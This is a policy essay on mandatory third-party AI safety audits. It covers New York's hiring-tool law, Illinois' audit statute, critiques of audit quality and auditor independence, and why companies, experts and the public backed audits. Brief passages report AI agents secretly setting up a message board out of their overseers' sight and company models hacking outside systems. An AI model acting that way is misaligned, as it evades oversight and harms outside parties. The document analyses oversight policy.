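Few employers seem to have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

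The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter employers if nobody looks for violations.

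The audits that did take place had problems too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An audit can leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the omission is disclosed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino analysed audits under the law and listed problems that included data reliability and coverage of demographic groups. They sell auditing software, but the law they were criticising creates demand for it.

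Legislators can fix much of this. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Illinois has also avoided the worst problem by requiring the frontier developers its law covers to register, so an official can check a short list to see who has published an audit. But its law, like New York's, sets no minimum audit result.

### Can audits reassure people without telling them much?

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), written after audits had spread through Britain's public services. Auditors can rarely observe directly whether a hospital gives good care or a university teaches well, so they check whether the organisation has a system for managing quality. The organisation learns to produce the policies, records and signatures that auditors look for. Readers take comfort from the audit report,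 although nobody has learned much about the care or the teaching. When a scandal reveals the failure, people tend to demand more audits.

Parts of AI auditing fit this description well. Illinois auditors must assess a developer's internal controls, and the White House accord calls for little else. A company could have a safety committee, full meeting minutes and signed forms, and still not notice that its AI agents have set up a secret message board.

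Raji and colleagues raise a similar concern about audits of companies' environmental and social records, where standards are so broad that certificates may become "cheap talk". They also describe how Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to a civil liberties group. That result did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs. CDT warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

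The Gujarat experiment is a good reply to Power because it includes both audits that failed and audits that worked. Under the old rules, auditors produced official reports that almost nobody believed. Under the new rules, auditors measured the pollution, someone else checked their measurements, and the factories cut their emissions. The new audits worked because they depended on evidence that could prove the client wrong.

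AI auditors can also look for such evidence. They can choose which tests to repeat, plant a harmless fake incident to see whether the company's monitors catch it, and trace a random sample of events, as METR did. Their report should also list what they did not examine. Power's criticism applies in full to a report that only confirms that the right policies exist.

### Who audits the auditors?

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai puts this question to the signatories of the White House accord. She objects that the accord doesn't define auditor independence or set out how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to examine a narrow part of them and then reports that the controls work well.

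She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships before an audit starts, and independent reviews of auditors' work. She also wants reports to state their scope and limits, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Strict accreditation would help established firms like hers and could shut out small research groups that know more about frontier models. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, because the text does leave these questions open. She also concedes that neither security assessors nor model specialists are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

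Desai sees progress in a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that helps fund AVERI. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. This brings together two kinds of expertise, but customers would still have to trust the people applying it.

An overseer can check auditors by repeating only a sample of their work, so there is no need for an endless chain of auditors checking auditors. In Gujarat, repeating one reading in five, along with the other changes, made reports much more truthful. An AI oversight board could similarly reopen a random sample of audits and publish how often it disagreed with them.

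That requires records that a second team can examine later. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. METR ran into this problem at OpenAI, where the agents' records gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them all in the time available, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for just 20 actions.

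## Why did groups with different aims come to agree?

The two biggest reasons for the agreement were that advocates had written detailed plans for audits years before many politicians wanted a plan, and that a small network of experts had carried those plans between companies, institutes and governments. The incidents of summer 2026 came too late to explain the first endorsements, and the companies' own interests explain only part of their support.

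There are five likely explanations, and dates, authorship, funding and polls can test each of them.

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Advocates had proposals ready | Detailed plans existed long before the laws, and advocates attached them to whatever problem came up |
| A network of experts spread the idea | The same people turn up in different institutions, and rules are strongest where they have most influence |
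| Incidents and public worry forced a change | Public support rose after the incidents, and endorsements followed |
| Companies stood to gain | Companies backed audits mainly where they got something in return |
| "Audit" could mean many things | Support was wide for audits in general and split when someone wrote down the details |

### Solutions that came before the problem

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate "streams": the problems people worry about, the policies specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the streams occasionally meet in a "policy window", which often closes quickly. Successful advocates, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Cairney's *Tips for policy success*). Cairney adds that politicians' attention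 often moves on before anyone can develop a workable solution, so it helps to have one ready.

AI audits fit this pattern well. Hadfield and Clark first circulated their plan for licensed private regulators in December 2019, and two members of Congress put a version of it into a draft bill in June 2026. California's 2024 safety bill included an annual audit requirement. Legislators in California and New York tried the idea again, and Illinois eventually enacted it in a law that borrowed most of its text from those two states. Advocates also proposed audits in response to one problem after another, from biased hiring software to the break-in at Hugging Face.

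Kingdon thought that proposals usually have to "soften", or change enough for more people to accept them. California's SB 813, for example, became law only after losing most of the legal protection it had offered to companies.

Frustration with Washington was part of the politics in Illinois. When Governor Pritzker signed the audit law, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar because "many are captive to special interests", Dougherty reported. The problem may have been the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had worried both Anthropic and some of Trump's advisers.

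Kingdon's account is better at explaining when a proposal succeeds than why that proposal wins over others. The 2020 report that recommended audits made nine other recommendations, and other people proposed compulsory insurance or government licences. Policy windows are also easy to identify afterwards. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in June 2025, and the governor then had it removed. The explanation that the politics weren't ready would fit any bill that fails.

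### What did the network of experts achieve?

Peter Haas, another political scientist, studied how experts influence governments. In *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, he defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a question that matters to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. Politicians turn to them when a problem is too technical for them to judge alone. The experts' influence lasts longer if they establish themselves inside government.

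Supporters of audits fit part of this description. They share a project, but some began with concerns about discrimination and others about catastrophe, and they have no agreed standards for judging an audit. They are therefore a looser group than the one Haas had in mind.

The careers of Miles Brundage and Jack Clark show how the idea could have spread from one organization to another. Brundage went from OpenAI to AVERI, the audit research institute, and now also sits on the EU's scientific panel. Clark developed regulatory markets with Hadfield while he was at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic, which later asked for a law on outside evaluation. This route is plausible but unproven, because Anthropic might have reached the same position after seeing what Mythos could do, regardless of who worked there.

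Haas and his colleagues tested their theory partly by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. A similar comparison for AI audits gives a mixed result. Yoshua Bengio, who later co-wrote AVERI's paper on audits, helped lead the drafting of Europe's code of practice, but the code calls for outside tests of models, not audits of companies. Britain has some of the best government testers but has not proposed requiring AI developers to be audited. Illinois, which has neither a famous testing institute nor a leading AI developer, passed the only such requirement.

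The experts therefore seem to have had more influence over the design of audits than over whether the law requires them. Haas similarly concluded that in older cases experts affected the form of a policy, but the distribution of power limited how far governments followed their advice. One study in his collection found that experts could reach agreement only in areas "removed from the political whirl". AI auditing was a political issue, which may be one reason its supporters still disagree about the details.

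Donors helped the network grow, but they did not create the demand for audits. AVERI, which they fund, launched more than a year after California's legislature first passed an audit clause.

The network's influence is hard to separate from that of its proposals, because the same people wrote and promoted them. A better test would be a place where legislators had the proposals but the network wasn't involved. Illinois comes closest, since its legislators could copy text from other states, but an advocacy group called Secure AI helped shape the bill there too.

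### Did the incidents change people's minds?

Important support came before the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in in July. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI openly endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed in May. The bill was already waiting for the governor's signature on 9 June, when *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described its broad support. Both companies published their proposals for federal law around the same time.

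The companies may have known more than the public did. Basu recounts a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But if the executives ignored those warnings, the warnings probably weren't why they asked for auditors.

The public had been worried for much longer. In an August 2023 poll covered in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 86% of respondents believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Axios also cited a KPMG study in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, though only 49% of Americans were confident their government could regulate it well. Support for regulation, combined with doubt about government, may help explain why outside experts appeal to people.

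Pollsters asked Americans about independent checks in three later surveys. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers a poll taken a few weeks before the break-in became public, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers one taken two months after.

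| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | Requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September 2026 | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

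These questions differ too much to show a trend, but there is no sign of a jump in support after July. Support was already so high that it had little room to rise. On a question that Quinnipiac repeated, 53% of people expected AI to do them more harm than good, little changed since March. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own community rose more, from 65% to 72% over the same period, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

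The break-ins involved AI agents acting on their own, but in September 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

Public opinion probably made audits safe for politicians to support. It may have mattered more as the November 2026 elections approached, since 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Public opinion can't explain why Illinois succeeded where other states had failed, because the public was already worried when California's governor vetoed audits in 2024 and when New York dropped them.

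The polls also don't show that people want private auditors. In another survey, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the company. Yet Americans had little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI, according to an October poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Someone with all these views might be happy with an expert public agency, a licensed private auditor or a mix of the two.

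The incidents had a clearer effect on what happened next. They helped lead Anthropic and OpenAI to offer evaluators inside access, and they put pressure on a White House that had resisted new rules. Brundage observed in January that outside scrutiny of a technology usually either jumps after an accident that kills many people or grows slowly over decades. Scrutiny of AI had grown quickly without such an accident, so other causes must have been at work before July.

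### What did the companies stand to gain?

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law even though a state law can't give them federal preemption, a federal ban on state rules. This is good evidence that they were not supporting audits only in exchange for preemption. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, which hoped that matching state laws would together form a national standard. Anthropic had less interest in preemption and said it would accept it only as part of a strong federal law.

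Legal protection doesn't explain much either. OpenAI announced its support for California's SB 813 in September, Xinhua reported, but by then the bill had lost most of its legal protection for certified companies. The insurance motive is clearest for the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors.

Some critics said the Illinois law "picks winners", according to *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’* (Reed, 2026). The law is unlikely to crush start-ups, because it exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Its effect on large rivals is a better reason for suspicion, because Anthropic already had outside reviewers and would have to change less to comply than a rival that had none. In Verasight's June poll, 43% of Americans thought the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they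 were mainly designed to protect the public.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show investors that someone else was checking its work. According to Basu, its leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Other companies may have had a simpler motive by September, which was to avoid regulation. Claims Journal describes the White House accord as a set of voluntary measures that executives accepted in place of new federal rules. For Meta, which had said little about audits before, promising to hire an auditor was a small concession in return.

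Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's request that the government be able to block releases, although a company gives up nothing by asking for a law until a legislature passes it. The larger difficulty is that sincere concern and self-interest often lead to the same behaviour. A company that fears an unsafe competitor and a company that wants to slow a competitor down would both ask for a law that binds everyone. Lobbying disclosures can't settle which motive is at work, because federal reports list the bills a company discussed and its total spending but don't have to include what it asked for.

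### A word with several meanings

People can work together without agreeing. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum that opened in Berkeley, California, in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and the environment. He depended on amateur collectors, university administrators, a wealthy patron and hired hands, all of whom had different reasons for taking part. They could all cooperate by working with the same animal specimens and map of California.

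Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects", which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but definite enough for all the groups to recognise as the same thing. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

The term "audit" has some of this flexibility. An insurer can see an audit as a source of data, a civil rights researcher as a way to find discrimination, and a government as a way to detect a hidden training run. Similarly, Trump's adviser David Sacks and Anthropic's Dario Amodei could both support the White House accord, though only Amodei stressed that more was needed.

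Illinois legislators approved a detailed text almost unanimously, so loose language can't explain their vote. But some vagueness remained. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards that nobody has yet written, so legislators could agree on this requirement without agreeing on what an auditor would do.

The comparison with the museum also has a limit. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, complained that people often applied "boundary object" to anything with a flexible meaning. A real one must also support shared work, in which people move between a loose common version and more precise versions for their own use. Grinnell made this possible by giving his collectors exact rules for gathering and describing specimens. AI auditors have precise versions, such as the compliance audit in Illinois, but no common rules for combining or comparing their results.

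### The case against audits

The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill. They argued that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this argument weak, because audits don't begin until 2028 and the auditors only have to check whether a company followed its own framework. The paper expects the law to encourage people to develop the missing skills and standards.

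The associations have a stronger point about standards than that reply suggests, because the Act makes nobody responsible for writing them. NYU Stern itself wants the state's emergency management agency to publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate. It also points out that developers' frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could meaningfully check. These are good reasons to write better standards and frameworks before 2028, but not to leave developers unaudited indefinitely.

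Some officials, including Trump, prefer self-policing instead. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the accord and had promised that morning not to "stifle" the technology. He worries that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China, and 69% of Americans agreed in September that staying ahead was important. Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned."

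OpenAI had that incentive too, yet its executives reportedly dismissed warnings from their own staff. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of respondents put safety ahead of innovation, according to Claims Journal. Even the accord calls for outside auditors, so officials and companies that favour self-policing mainly object to a legal duty, not to outside checks.

Critics on the other side fear that weak rules will displace strong ones. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that standards written by industry could work like a ban on state regulation by stopping states from passing anything stricter. The institute objects to weak federal standards in general rather than to audits, but its warning applies to any federal audit law that overrides state ones. NYU Stern is more hopeful and expects a patchwork of state laws to push Congress into passing a strong national law.

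The outcome AI Now fears has already happened in New York, which dropped its audit requirement to match California's law after negotiations that, according to NYU Stern, industry heavily influenced. If Congress limits how strict state audit laws can be, instead of setting a minimum, states that want stricter rules could lose them in the same way.
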